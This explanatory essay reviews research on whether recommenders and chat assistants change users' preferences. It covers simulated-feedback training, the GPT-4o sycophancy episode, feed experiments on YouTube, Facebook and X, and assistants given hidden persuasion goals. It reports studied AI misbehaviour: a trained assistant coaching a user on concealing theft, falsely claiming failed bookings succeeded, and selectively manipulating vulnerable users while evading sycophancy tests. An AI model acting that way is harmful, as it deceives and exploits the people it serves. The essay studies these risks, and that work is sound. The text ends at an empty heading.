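The idea is older than chat assistants. In *Optimisation in manipulating humans*, the researcher Stuart Armstrong considers an AI that is tasked with satisfying human preferences and can alter them, for instance by drugs, brain surgery or extreme propaganda. He expects it to give people whichever values are easiest to satisfy.

Armstrong suggests a way to detect this. The goal "satisfy human preferences" can be written in many ways that are equivalent as long as the AI can't change people. If small differences between these versions lead the AI to push people towards very different values, it must be manipulating them. But he points out that the test would miss an AI that turned people into "yes-men" who agree to whatever it suggests. That would score well under almost any version of the goal, so the versions would all lead to the same result.

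The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who also co-wrote the DR-MDP paper, made a related argument in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. As Carroll and colleagues summarise it, an AI system straightforwardly optimised to satisfy people's future preferences will try to make those preferences easier to satisfy.

In 2020, David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike introduced the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for changes that a learning system causes in its own future data, such as a change in what its users like. They studied hidden incentives to cause such shifts. For example, a developer may train each version of a recommender to look only one step ahead, so that it gains nothing from changing its users. But if an outer process keeps whichever versions perform best over time, it can select versions that happen to change users in ways that improve performance, which restores the incentive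 the developer removed from training.

Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Charles Evans call it "user tampering" when a recommender manipulates its users' opinions as part of maximising long-term engagement. In their simulation, a recommender of political content learned to polarise users with its early recommendations, because polarised users responded more predictably to later ones. The system learned the behaviour in Bob's example, but with simulated users whose opinions changed according to rules the researchers had written.

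### Training an assistant on simulated approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether a chat assistant would learn harmful ways of winning approval. This early study used a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has about 8 billion parameters and had already gone through safety training.

Another language model generated roughly 128,000 opening situations. The assistant responded to each in a conversation of only one or two turns, and a third model, playing the user, rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations as if users had given them a thumbs-up, and the lowest-rated sixteenth as if users had given them a thumbs-down. They adjusted the assistant to make the first group more likely and the second less likely, then repeated the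 process.

There were four settings:

- In the therapy setting, users described a problem such as gambling, drinking or violent urges, and the simulated users approved of replies that indulged it. The assistant learned to encourage them. When a pharmacist with a gambling habit wondered about taking medication from work to sell, the trained assistant called the plan clever and advised her on keeping the theft from being noticed.
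- In the booking setting, the assistant tried to book a flight or a table with a tool that always failed, and users could not see the error. They gave low ratings when it admitted the failure. It learned to claim that the booking had gone through, to carry on as though nothing had happened, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea anyway.
- In the advice setting, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. If they did it, they had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation higher. The assistant learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more of the simulated users went ahead.
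- In the political setting, users revealed their opinions in their questions, and the assistant learned to agree strongly, even with extreme views.

Before training, the model behaved acceptably except for some lapses in the advice setting. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme. Williams and colleagues found the same pattern in Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters.

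In those runs every user rewarded bad behaviour, which is implausible for people seeking therapy, so the researchers repeated the therapy setting with a mixed population. Most users now approved of sound advice, while a minority, whose profiles described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, approved of encouragement. Even when the minority was 2% of users, the assistant learned to behave harmfully towards them and properly towards everyone else.

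The word "gullible" might have made vulnerable users too easy to identify, so the researchers tried other cues. In one version, vulnerable and other users began with identical messages, and the assistant could tell them apart only from the rest of the conversation. After training, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of conversations with the others. In another version, the only difference was the user's favourite colour, and the assistant learned to treat people who liked red as the vulnerable ones. The cue therefore need not be related to vulnerability, as long as it predicts who will approve.

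Targeting also makes the problem hard to detect. After training in which 2% of users were vulnerable, the assistant scored about the same as the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. Safety training and data filtering helped only partly and sometimes made the manipulation subtler.

### How much the simulation shows

No real person gave any of these ratings. Williams and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that an experiment with real users would have been very expensive and ethically doubtful. They say their aim was to show that such behaviour can emerge in plausible circumstances, not to estimate how often it does. For that, only a few real users need to reward harmful replies. They expect this because people like validation, may not foresee later harm, and can't see everything an assistant does. They also cite a study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues from the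 same year, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real human evaluators in lower-stakes tasks involving questions of fact and computer code.

The 2% result is a good answer to the objection that very few people are so easily pleased. It is a weaker answer to the objection that their ratings wouldn't form a clear enough pattern. A language model told to play a gullible patient probably rewards encouragement much more dependably than a real person in distress, who might feel patronised, change her mind or never leave a rating. The advice setting is weaker evidence still, because the harmful choice always turned out pleasantly, which Williams and colleagues themselves call unrealistic.

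Researchers differ on how far to trust simulated users in general. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), a paper on language models that compete for audiences, cites a growing body of work suggesting that training with simulated users holds substantial promise. *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark for manipulation in multi-turn conversations, also relies on simulated users but cautions that they may not capture the emotional swings, irrationality and resistance of real people. Resistance matters most here, because users who push back give low ratings, which train the system to stop doing what they objected to.

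The experiment also does not show that the assistant changed what anyone wanted. Williams and colleagues call the behaviour "feedback gaming" and reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes, such as those to preferences or values. The gambling pharmacist already wanted someone to tell her that the risk was acceptable, and the assistant learned to say so. The assistant produced false beliefs in the booking setting and changed a choice in the advice setting. The simulated users existed only during the conversation, so no new preference could have lasted beyond it.

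The work by Williams and colleagues also didn't test the theorem about long horizons. They tried adding up reward over as many as ten steps, but training became unstable, and harmful behaviour didn't increase significantly compared with one or two steps. They attributed this to a weak training method. The gradual influence that the theorem describes therefore remains a prediction for chat assistants.

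### Incentives, behaviour and intention

A training objective can create an incentive to influence users even if the trained system never influences anyone, because the system learned something easier or training stopped too early. Analysing the objective is enough to show that the incentive exists, as with Bob, but finding out whether a particular system learned the behaviour requires observing it. In the therapy experiment, the incentive was present and the assistant did learn the behaviour.

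Carroll and colleagues define an incentive broadly enough to include accidental influence. Suppose a recommender's only goal is to choose videos at random, and a random mixture happens to change people's tastes. Every best-scoring policy then influences people, so by this definition there is an incentive to influence them, even though the change in taste does not raise the score. Other researchers use "incentive" only where changing the person is part of how the system raises its score. We can test for this by holding the person's standards fixed in the model. If Bob could never come to like conspiracy theories, exposing him to them would lose 100 points every time, so in his case the gain does come from changing him. The random recommender would score the same whether or not anyone's tastes changed.

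Intention would require more than either kind of incentive. On one common understanding, the system would have to act in order to influence the user. Williams and colleagues looked for signs of this by letting a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied. In that reasoning, the model nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, and quite often described deceiving or manipulating her for her own benefit. In rare cases it stated a harmful motive outright.

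This looks like evidence of intent, but other research has found that a model's written reasoning can differ from how it actually arrives at an answer. Williams and colleagues draw no firm conclusion and call the pattern "motivated reasoning", after the human habit of finding reasons for what one is already inclined to do. The users in the therapy setting would have received the same bad advice with or without intent, but intent does affect whether the advice counts as manipulation under definitions that require it, such as Susser and colleagues' definition.

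### Approval from real users

The closest equivalent of the experiment with real people comes from Meta. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a chat model partly on the heart reactions that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a reply. About one message in a thousand receives a heart. The researchers used a million examples to build a reward model that predicts how likely a reply is to get a heart. They then trained three versions of the assistant with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety but different weights on predicted hearts (0, 0.1 and 0.3).

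Each of the three versions answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users. The rate of hearts rose by 9.7% with the moderate weight and by 28% with the heavy one. The base rate was very low, so the 28% increase amounts to about 1.28 hearts per thousand messages instead of 1. In tests before the release, the helpfulness score fell by 4% with the moderate weight and 16% with the heavy one, and the safety score fell as well.

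The assistant mostly learned a cheerful tone and a habit of saying goodbye. Users tend to give hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% and 2.8% in the two versions trained on hearts, and the most heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was still typing. Both versions also asked roughly half as many follow-up questions, so in this case training on approval made the assistant more inclined to end conversations than to prolong them.

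This is far milder than encouraging theft. The training kept separate rewards for safety and helpfulness, which the main experiments of Williams and colleagues did not, and a heart is a different signal from a rating out of ten. But some of the findings agree with the simulations. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where users are more likely to be lonely or upset. The reward model sometimes marked down justified refusals, because people seldom give hearts to refusals, and it was poor at telling true replies from false ones. Worse advice to a small group of vulnerable users could also go unnoticed in averages over a million prompts. No published study seems to have repeated the test for targeting with real users.

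The best-known case of approval training going wrong happened in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. By the company's count, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

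The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it can favour agreeable answers. Changes to the model's memory and training data may also have contributed. OpenAI's own early assessment doesn't compare the update with and without the thumbs ratings, so the episode fits the theory well but can't show how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

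It is also unclear how new the use of thumbs ratings was. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company generally uses them to shape its models. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, took the later account to mean that the GPT‑4o update was the first with an additional reward based on these ratings. He considers including thumbs-up data at all risky because he doesn't think anyone understands all the ways it can go wrong.

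User approval influenced the update a second time, when OpenAI decided whether to release it. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, and OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy. But the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, and the company released it on that basis. This is the kind of outer selection that Krueger and his co-authors warned about. Even if a developer removed user ratings from training, choosing which version to release by how much people liked it would still favour versions that are good at winning approval. Han and colleagues recommend a similar practice. They suggest using their predicted heart scores, alongside other checks, to help decide which models to release, because the predictions closely tracked the real scores across ten earlier models.

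In its first account, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would instead give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This change should help if people tire of flattery, as the clickbait reader tires of misleading headlines. But it also gives more weight to influence that takes time to increase satisfaction. Nor would it help Alice, because she remained satisfied in the long term after her assistant soothed her into giving up her diet.

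## Have recommender systems changed what people want?

Recommender systems change what people see and what they click on. Whether they also change what people want is much less certain, partly because researchers have mostly measured other things. A video app might start recommending cookery videos to a woman who has shown little interest in cooking. At first this changes only her exposure, meaning what the app shows her. Her behaviour changes if she clicks on more of these videos, and her stated attitude changes if she says in a survey that she now likes cooking programmes. To show a lasting change in taste, researchers would have to find that she still seeks out cookery months later, even on a service that doesn't recommend it.

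### What click records can't show

Suppose a video app shows a user 100 videos in January, 20 of them about cooking, and she clicks on 5 of the 20. In June it shows her another 100, 60 of them about cooking, and she clicks on 15 of the 60. Her clicks on cooking videos have tripled, but she still clicks on one in four of those she is shown, so the app may have changed only what she sees.

Suppose a woman used to click on a quarter of the cooking videos an app showed her, and now clicks on half. The app may have given her a taste for cooking. It may also have got better at picking videos that suit tastes she already had, such as baking rather than barbecues. Or she may have moved into a flat with a decent kitchen. The app's click records could look the same in all three cases, so the increase alone doesn't show that the app changed what she wants.

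*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the underlying problem as circular. People's preferences affect what a system recommends and what they choose from it, and what they watch can then change those preferences. Developers also train recommenders on choices that earlier recommendations influenced.

Researchers can separate the effect of recommendations from other causes by assigning people to different recommendations at random. Other changes in people's lives, such as moving into a better flat, will then be about equally common in each group, so a clear difference between the groups must come from the recommendations. But one group may have been shown videos that better matched what they already wanted. To rule that out, researchers also need to offer both groups the same choices afterwards,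 or ask them the same questions.

Without random assignment, even very large studies are hard to interpret. Liu and colleagues discuss a study by Ribeiro and colleagues of more than 330,000 YouTube videos and nearly 6 million commenters. People who commented on milder fringe channels were more likely to comment later on far-right ones, but YouTube may not have caused this, since they may have already been moving toward those channels. Other researchers have used automated accounts, in one case 100,000 of them, to see what YouTube recommends after a given viewing history. This method measures exposure well, but it can't measure changes in opinion because automated accounts have no opinions.

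### Ratings and rankings

In controlled experiments, teams led by Dan Cosley (2003) and Gediminas Adomavicius (2013) altered the ratings that a recommender displayed, and people's own ratings shifted toward the altered ones. A displayed rating can therefore act as a performative prediction, one that influences the outcome it predicts, and look more accurate than it was.

But a rating that someone gives just after seeing a displayed number is weak evidence about her taste. She may be unsure what three stars means on a film site and use the number as a guide, without being any keener to see the film again.

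The order of a list strongly affects what people click. *An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) measured this effect on Google and Bing with a browser extension. The researchers recruited 85 people, personally or by email, to install it. Each time a participant searched, the extension chose an arrangement of the results at random, such as one with the first two swapped, and applied it before the page appeared. It never added or rewrote results, and people in a trial run gave no sign of noticing the changes. Over five months the researchers collected about 45,600 usable clicks, nearly all of them on Google.

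In Google's own order, the top result received 43% of clicks. When the extension moved it down one place, its share fell to 24%, and moving it down two places cut its clicks by more than half. Whichever result came first got the most clicks on average. Google's order did seem to reflect relevance, because its usual top result drew more clicks in first place than other results did when they were moved there. But if a search engine put a slightly worse result first, that result would still have the most clicks in the engine's records.

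The effect is smaller for advertisements. Hardt and colleagues draw on an earlier study of search advertising, in which an advert in the second slot received about 2.3 clicks per hundred views. Showing it in the first slot added roughly half a click per hundred views, an increase of 21%.

The search experiment sets a lower limit on Google's performative power, which is the most it could change people's behaviour by changing its ranking. It is not evidence that anyone's tastes changed. Their behaviour may have changed because people trust the search engine's order, or stop reading once they find something good enough. The analysis also assumes that rearranging the results of one search has no effect on what a participant does in the next, so it was not designed to detect a lasting change.

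### Slanted recommendations on a copy of YouTube

Liu and colleagues ran four experiments, with 8,883 people in total, to test whether recommendations change opinions. They built a site that looked like YouTube and filled it with real YouTube videos about gun control or the minimum wage. In the first three experiments, each participant saw a starting video and then chose what to watch next from four recommendations, up to five videos in total. One group got balanced recommendations, two on the same side as the video just watched and two on the opposite side. The other group got slanted ones, three on the same side and one on the opposite side. Participants watched for 23 minutes on average, and answered questions about the issue a week beforehand and again straight afterwards.

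The slant changed what people watched. Conservatives chose liberal videos 12 percentage points less often with slanted recommendations than with balanced ones, about what random clicking would produce. Liberals chose them 6 points more often.

Opinions barely moved. On a scale from 0 to 1, the experiments could reliably detect differences as small as 0.02 to 0.04, depending on the experiment, yet nearly all the comparisons showed no significant difference. Both exceptions were in one of the minimum-wage experiments, where slanted recommendations left conservatives 0.03 further to the right, and moderates who had started with a conservative video 0.05 further.

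The fourth experiment tested the idea of a "rabbit hole", in which recommendations lead people to ever more extreme videos. Participants watched a fixed sequence of videos about the minimum wage that either stayed equally extreme or became more so. Across the four experiments, Liu and colleagues found no substantial polarising effect. They also found that the real YouTube recommendations they had collected didn't become more extreme.

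The researchers point out that 23 minutes of exposure is long for this kind of research. The median was 101 seconds in a decade of comparable experiments in the journal that published their study, and many of those experiments did change opinions. But their two groups saw a fairly similar mix of videos. Each participant made at most four choices, so even a difference of 12 percentage points amounts to about half a video per person.

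The starting video, by contrast, did affect moderates' opinions, depending on whether it was liberal or conservative, so the videos could evidently persuade people. The experiments therefore suggest that modestly changing the mix of recommended videos has little effect within half an hour. They are weaker evidence that recommended videos have no effect.

### Three months on Facebook

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports a much longer test, run around the 2020 US presidential election. The test was part of a joint project between Meta and outside academics. The lead academics had the final say over the analysis plan, and Meta could not block publication. The sample was 23,377 Facebook users. For three months, the researchers showed the treated users less from friends, pages and groups that shared their political leaning.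 Such sources supplied 36.2% of what these users saw, compared with 53.7% in the control group.

The experiment had no detectable effect on eight measures of political attitudes, including hostility towards the other party and belief in false claims. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on each. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers are spread. A shift of 0.12 is quite small, and would move someone from the exact middle of the population to about the 55th percentile.

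The users' behaviour is harder to interpret. Treated users engaged less with like-minded content in total, but with a larger share of the like-minded content they saw. After three months of seeing less of it, they may have wanted it as much as before, or even more. Or the posts that still reached them despite the demotion may have been the most appealing ones. The engagement figures can't distinguish between these explanations, which are the same two as with the cookery videos.

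The experiment increased people's exposure to sources with the opposite political leaning only modestly, and exposure to sources with no clear leaning rose more. Politics was a small part of the feed, making up 6.9% of what the median US user saw.

### Switching X's feed on and off

Another study from the Meta project, by Andrew Guess and colleagues, replaced the algorithmic feeds of Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports that these users engaged less and saw a substantially different mix of political content, but their political attitudes did not detectably change. Gauthier and colleagues suspected that switching off an algorithm might not undo its earlier effects.

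The researchers could test this on X because in 2023 it let users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. They worked without the company's cooperation. Their main sample was 4,965 active US users, about three quarters of whom had been using the algorithmic feed. The researchers randomly assigned each user to one of the two feeds, regardless of which one they had been using, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks.

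Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm moved opinions to the right. Those who switched were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. An index combining all the questions on policy and current events shifted by 0.12 standard deviations. Party identification and hostility towards the other party did not change.

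Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Three times as many participants had started on the algorithmic feed as on the chronological one, so the sample was not too small to detect such an effect.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the accounts that people follow. X's algorithm showed users more posts by political activists and fewer by news organisations, and people who switched to it began following more conservative activists. A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a user follows, so these activists would still appear in it after she turned the algorithm off. The researchers could record the feeds of a smaller group. In that group, people who had switched to the algorithm had 60% more posts by conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than people who had not.

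This is the best experimental evidence so far that a commercial recommender has changed people's attitudes, and the ranking of policy issues comes closer to a preference than anything else these trials measured. But people who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't observe, such as wanting more control, and may react differently to an algorithm. The change also appeared mainly among Republicans and independents, and most participants self-reported whether they had stuck to their assigned feed.

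The evidence that the change lasts is also indirect. Participants answered the final survey before leaving their assigned feeds, so the experiment didn't track anyone who used the algorithm for seven weeks and then stopped. Continuing to follow an account takes no effort, so it doesn't necessarily mean that someone still wants to read it.

The study also doesn't show that X's system gained anything from the change in opinion. Posts in the algorithmic feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed, and people who switched to the algorithmic feed used X more. The political shift could be a side effect of showing people popular posts. The incentive in the Bob example exists only if a person is worth more to the system after the change than before it, and nobody has tested that here.

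Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) changed how people on X felt about the opposing party by using a browser extension to move posts that expressed partisan animosity or anti-democratic attitudes up or down in the algorithmic feed. An expert commenting for Science Media Centre Spain thought this helped explain the mixed evidence, because changing how much people see from each side often has little effect, while changing how much hostility they see has a measurable one. The expert noted that the experiment measured only short-term effects and took place in the most heated phase of the 2024 election, among users whose feeds were already full of politics.

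### What simulations add

Researchers can rarely alter a real platform's recommendations for years, so some simulate the users instead. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) built simulated shoppers from real Amazon purchase histories. For each purchase, a shopper either picks from the recommended list or chooses independently, and the program periodically retrains the recommender on the results. The feedback loop made individual shoppers' purchases more varied but concentrated overall demand on a few popular items.

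Four months later, the same group revised the finding about individuals in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026), which simulated music listeners as well as shoppers. Users who relied heavily on recommendations could still end up with more varied consumption than users who relied on them less. But when the researchers kept reliance constant and followed users over time, variety fell with every recommender they tested. Comparisons between levels of reliance had missed this decline because they used only results from the end of the simulation.

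These results depend on the rules that the simulated users follow, which include very little that could be called taste. When a shopper chooses for herself, her shortlist is 40% generally popular items, 40% items she has often bought before, and 20% unfamiliar items. The program then scores each item by its popularity, with a bonus for rare items and some random noise. The formula has no term for how much she likes each item. The researchers call it a "structured null model", meaning a baseline that is more realistic than random choice.

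The simulations therefore show that consumption can narrow without any change in what people want, not that recommenders cause such a change. When a shopper buys a recommended item, the purchase shapes both her later recommendations and her own shortlist. A company that saw the same narrowing in its records couldn't conclude that it had changed anyone's taste.

### Why the results differ

The experiments on Facebook and X conflict less than they first appear to. Both found no effect on hostility towards the other party. The opinions that changed on X were about policy priorities and current events, which Gauthier and colleagues think are less rigid. The overall shift on X was 0.12 standard deviations, right at the limit of what Nyhan and colleagues could rule out on Facebook, so a slightly smaller effect there could have gone unnoticed.

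Length of exposure explains less than one might expect. Opinions on gun control changed little after 23 minutes of video, which is unsurprising for such a short exposure. But seven weeks on X measurably changed attitudes, while three months on Facebook did not.

The choice of comparison probably matters more. Liu and colleagues compared two algorithms that differed by one recommendation in four. Nyhan and colleagues compared Facebook's usual feed with a version containing less like-minded content. On X, people who switched from the algorithmic to the chronological feed still saw posts from accounts they had followed while using the algorithm. None of these comparisons shows what people would have wanted if they had never used a recommender, which a true no-action baseline would require.

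An experiment that changes the feed for some users also can't undo the feed's effects on everyone. If politicians and newspapers have learned from feeds that angry posts attract attention, a reader who switches to a chronological feed will still see angry posts, and her friends who still use the algorithm will talk to her about what they saw. About one in ten thousand of the site's 231 million monthly US users took part in the Facebook experiment. Any effect that works through society as a whole would have reached the treated and control groups alike, so comparing them would not have measured it.

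### Two readings of the null results

One reading is that feeds have little effect on political opinions because people mostly choose content that suits the opinions they already have. In the YouTube-style experiments, liberals and conservatives watched more videos from their own side than they would have by choosing at random, even when the recommendations were balanced. Liu and colleagues also mention a longer experiment with more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users, in which nudges led people to watch more balanced news but had no detectable effect on their attitudes. Several large trials with different designs have failed to find the dramatic changes that the platforms' critics described, and it would be unreasonable to dismiss them all as too short or too weak.

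The other reading is that the experiments came too late. Most participants had used algorithmic feeds before the experiments began, so if a feed changes people mainly when they first use it, removing it later would not reveal the change. The result on X supports this reading, though it covers only one platform in one summer. Experiments in which people stop using a platform altogether also offer weak support. Gauthier and colleagues cite one from 2018 in which leaving Facebook reduced political polarisation, and another from 2020 in which it lowered reported support for Trump, but not by enough to meet the researchers' own threshold for significance.

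Small effects are also hard to detect. *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (Liu, Baum and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the YouTube-style research, acknowledges practical limits on how small an effect academic experiments can detect. Smaller shifts could still matter on a large platform, and averages can hide larger changes in a few users.

The null results are strong evidence against large, rapid changes in most people's political loyalties. They are much weaker evidence about slow changes, first exposure or vulnerable minorities, and almost no evidence about tastes outside politics. Many people settled their party loyalty and their views on gun control long ago. If the laboratory finding about weak preferences holds outside the laboratory, it should be easier for recommenders to change which music or hobbies someone likes. Barlacchi and colleagues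 cite field studies in which recommendations reduced the variety of people's listening, but variety is a measure of behaviour, and people can play the same few artists all year without liking them any more than before.

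## What happens when an assistant serves someone else's aim?

A feed mostly affects which items people see. An assistant can also describe the items, compare them and argue for one, and the company that runs it can tell it which one to argue for. These instructions usually go in a system prompt, which is text the model receives before the conversation starts and the user doesn't see. Several research groups have put hidden goals in a system prompt and measured what people then chose or believed. The results show how well an assistant can steer people when told to, but not whether training would lead it to steer them without instructions.

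### Selling books

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, recruited 2,012 regular e-book readers in the US and asked each to pick a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. Participants expected to receive the book they picked. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

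Some participants used an ordinary search page that placed sponsored books near the top. The rest talked to an assistant built on one of five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. One version of the assistant listed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. The other three had instructions to persuade people to choose sponsored books. One of those three came with a warning and "Sponsored" labels, and another had instructions to hide what it was doing.

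| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books listed first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat with persuasion, warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat with concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Replacing search with chat didn't significantly change how many participants chose a sponsored book. But when the assistant argued for the sponsored books instead of only listing them first, 34 more out of every hundred participants chose one. The researchers picked the sponsored books at random, so those books can't have been better on average. The warning and labels lowered the rate by 5.7 points, a drop that could be due to chance. All five models had similar effects.

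The assistants often embellished, but they rarely made things up. Fabrication was only 3 percentage points more common in descriptions of sponsored books than in descriptions of other books. A bigger difference was that the assistants attached caveats to the other books or described them in a flat sentence or two. These two habits predicted whether someone would choose a sponsored book better than any kind of praise did. This is only a correlation, because the assistants chose their tactics in response to each conversation, but it suggests that an assistant can sell one book mainly by being unenthusiastic about the others.

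*Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024) had already found a large effect with an older model. In the experiment, 528 people in the UK had ten minutes with a shopping assistant based on GPT-4, then said which of two Haruki Murakami novels they would buy. The assistant had instructions to favour one novel subtly, without lying.

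The assistant had been instructed to favour *Norwegian Wood*, a realistic novel. One participant told it that she liked fantasy and crime novels. It acknowledged that *Kafka on the Shore*, which has talking cats, might suit her better, but asked whether she would enjoy something outside her usual genres. When she said she was open to new things, it complimented her adventurous spirit and recommended *Norwegian Wood*, using her answer as a reason for her to ignore her usual taste.

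Werner and colleagues estimate that 36% of participants would have switched books if the assistant had favoured the other one. This estimate compares an assistant that favours one book with an assistant that favours the other, so the difference from a neutral assistant would be smaller. The purchase was hypothetical, and the researchers chose two similar novels so that few people would have a strong preference between them.

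### What people noticed

Most participants in the study by Salvi and colleagues didn't notice the steering, but those who did could usually tell which books it favoured. The detection scores in the table combine these two results. Participants were asked whether they had perceived any bias and, if so, which books the assistant or search page had favoured. Each participant's score was the share of the books they named that were sponsored, not the share of sponsored books they found, and anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. With ordinary persuasion, 22.3% of participants noticed a bias and about 80% of the books they named were sponsored, so the average score across all participants was 17.9%. With concealed persuasion, only 14.6% noticed a bias.

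Concealment also made the assistant less persuasive. To avoid notice, it tailored its pitch to the user about half as much and gave the other books fuller descriptions. It still persuaded far more people than the neutral assistant did.

Participants in the Murakami experiment were much better at noticing, and 61% said that the assistant had tried to influence them. The other 39% missed it, even though participants in this experiment had more help. Werner and colleagues had told all participants that the assistant worked for a seller who preferred to sell some books over others. Participants also had only two books to consider, were asked directly about steering, and could earn £2 for a correct answer.

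The assistant significantly shifted people's choices even when they noticed the steering, though the effect seemed somewhat larger among those who didn't. The "Sponsored" labels didn't protect people much either. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people take a label as information about the book without becoming suspicious of the assistant's arguments. But choosing a labelled book isn't necessarily a mistake, because a sponsored book may still be good.

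### Steering people towards harm

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an assistant could move people towards harmful options. The researchers gave 233 participants hypothetical scenarios about either purchases or emotional problems. Each scenario had one good option and three harmful ones, such as paying for far more than the buyer needed, or blaming oneself for a conflict. Participants rated the options before and after talking to an assistant. Some had a neutral assistant that tried to help, while others had one with a hidden aim of promoting a harmful option.

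In the emotional scenarios, participants switched to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases with the manipulative assistant and 12.8% with the neutral one. For purchases, the figures are 62.3% and 35.8% in the paper's abstract but 61.4% and 28.3% in its results section. The gap between the assistants is large either way, but the neutral assistant's figures are also surprisingly high, given that it was supposed to help.

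Most participants called the manipulative assistant helpful. In the purchase scenarios 13.2% mentioned signs of a hidden motive, and in the emotional scenarios 8.1% did. The researchers didn't ask about hidden motives, so more people may have had suspicions they didn't mention.

Another group of participants talked to an assistant that had the same kind of hidden aim plus a list of established psychological tactics, such as guilt trips and false urgency. The tactics didn't lead more people to switch to harmful options. Participants switched in 59.6% of purchase cases and 41.5% of emotional ones, almost the same as with the hidden aim alone.

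### Manipulating often and manipulating well

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study from Google DeepMind. It distinguishes how often a model uses manipulative tactics (its propensity) from how much it changes what people believe or do (its efficacy). The researchers ran nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, using Gemini 3 Pro. Participants discussed a public policy, a choice between two investment funds, or a choice between two food supplements.

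In one version, the researchers gave the model a hidden position to argue for and told it to use tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt. In the second version, they also gave it a hidden position, but they didn't mention those tactics and told it not to deceive people. A third group read one-sided information cards instead of talking to a model.

The researchers counted manipulative tactics only in the conversations about public policy. In those, 30.3% of the model's replies contained at least one such tactic when it was told to use them, and 8.8% when it wasn't. But the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's views on policy or got them to agree to sign a petition, and both did better than the cards. In the other two domains, the manipulative instructions increased the model's influence on some measures, such as how often people reversed their preference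 between supplements.

Appeals to fear or guilt may have backfired, since people whose conversations included them were less likely to change their minds. People were more likely to change their minds when their conversations included disparagement of other groups. These correlations were exploratory, and the researchers didn't correct for the number of comparisons they made.

The model was most effective in conversations about investments and least effective in those about health, where the version without manipulative instructions strengthened people's existing preferences less than the cards did. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the model's safety training may have made it dull on health topics. The cards may also have been more convincing there because they were presented as reviews from a focus group.

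Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, found a similar gap between tactics and results in everyday advice. They had 1,035 people in the US and UK ask GPT-4o a question such as whether to start investing. The model had a hidden harmful aim in some conversations, such as serving a company's commercial interests, and a hidden aim meant to benefit people in others. Participants rated their agreement with a related statement before and after the conversation, for example that investing more money is generally beneficial even when the risk is high. Harmful aims roughly doubled the odds that someone's belief would move in the harmful direction.

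The researchers then applied existing tests for deceptive or manipulative language to the conversations. Nearly all the tests failed to predict how much people's beliefs had changed. The exception, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of only 0.14 with belief change.

In all three studies, a hidden aim had much of its effect without the familiar pressure tactics. This fits the book experiment, in which caveats and flat descriptions best predicted success. Neither is among the eight tactics that Akbulut and colleagues counted. An auditor who searched transcripts for guilt trips and false deadlines could easily miss an assistant that steered people by describing some books less enthusiastically than others.

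### Favourite brands without a sponsor

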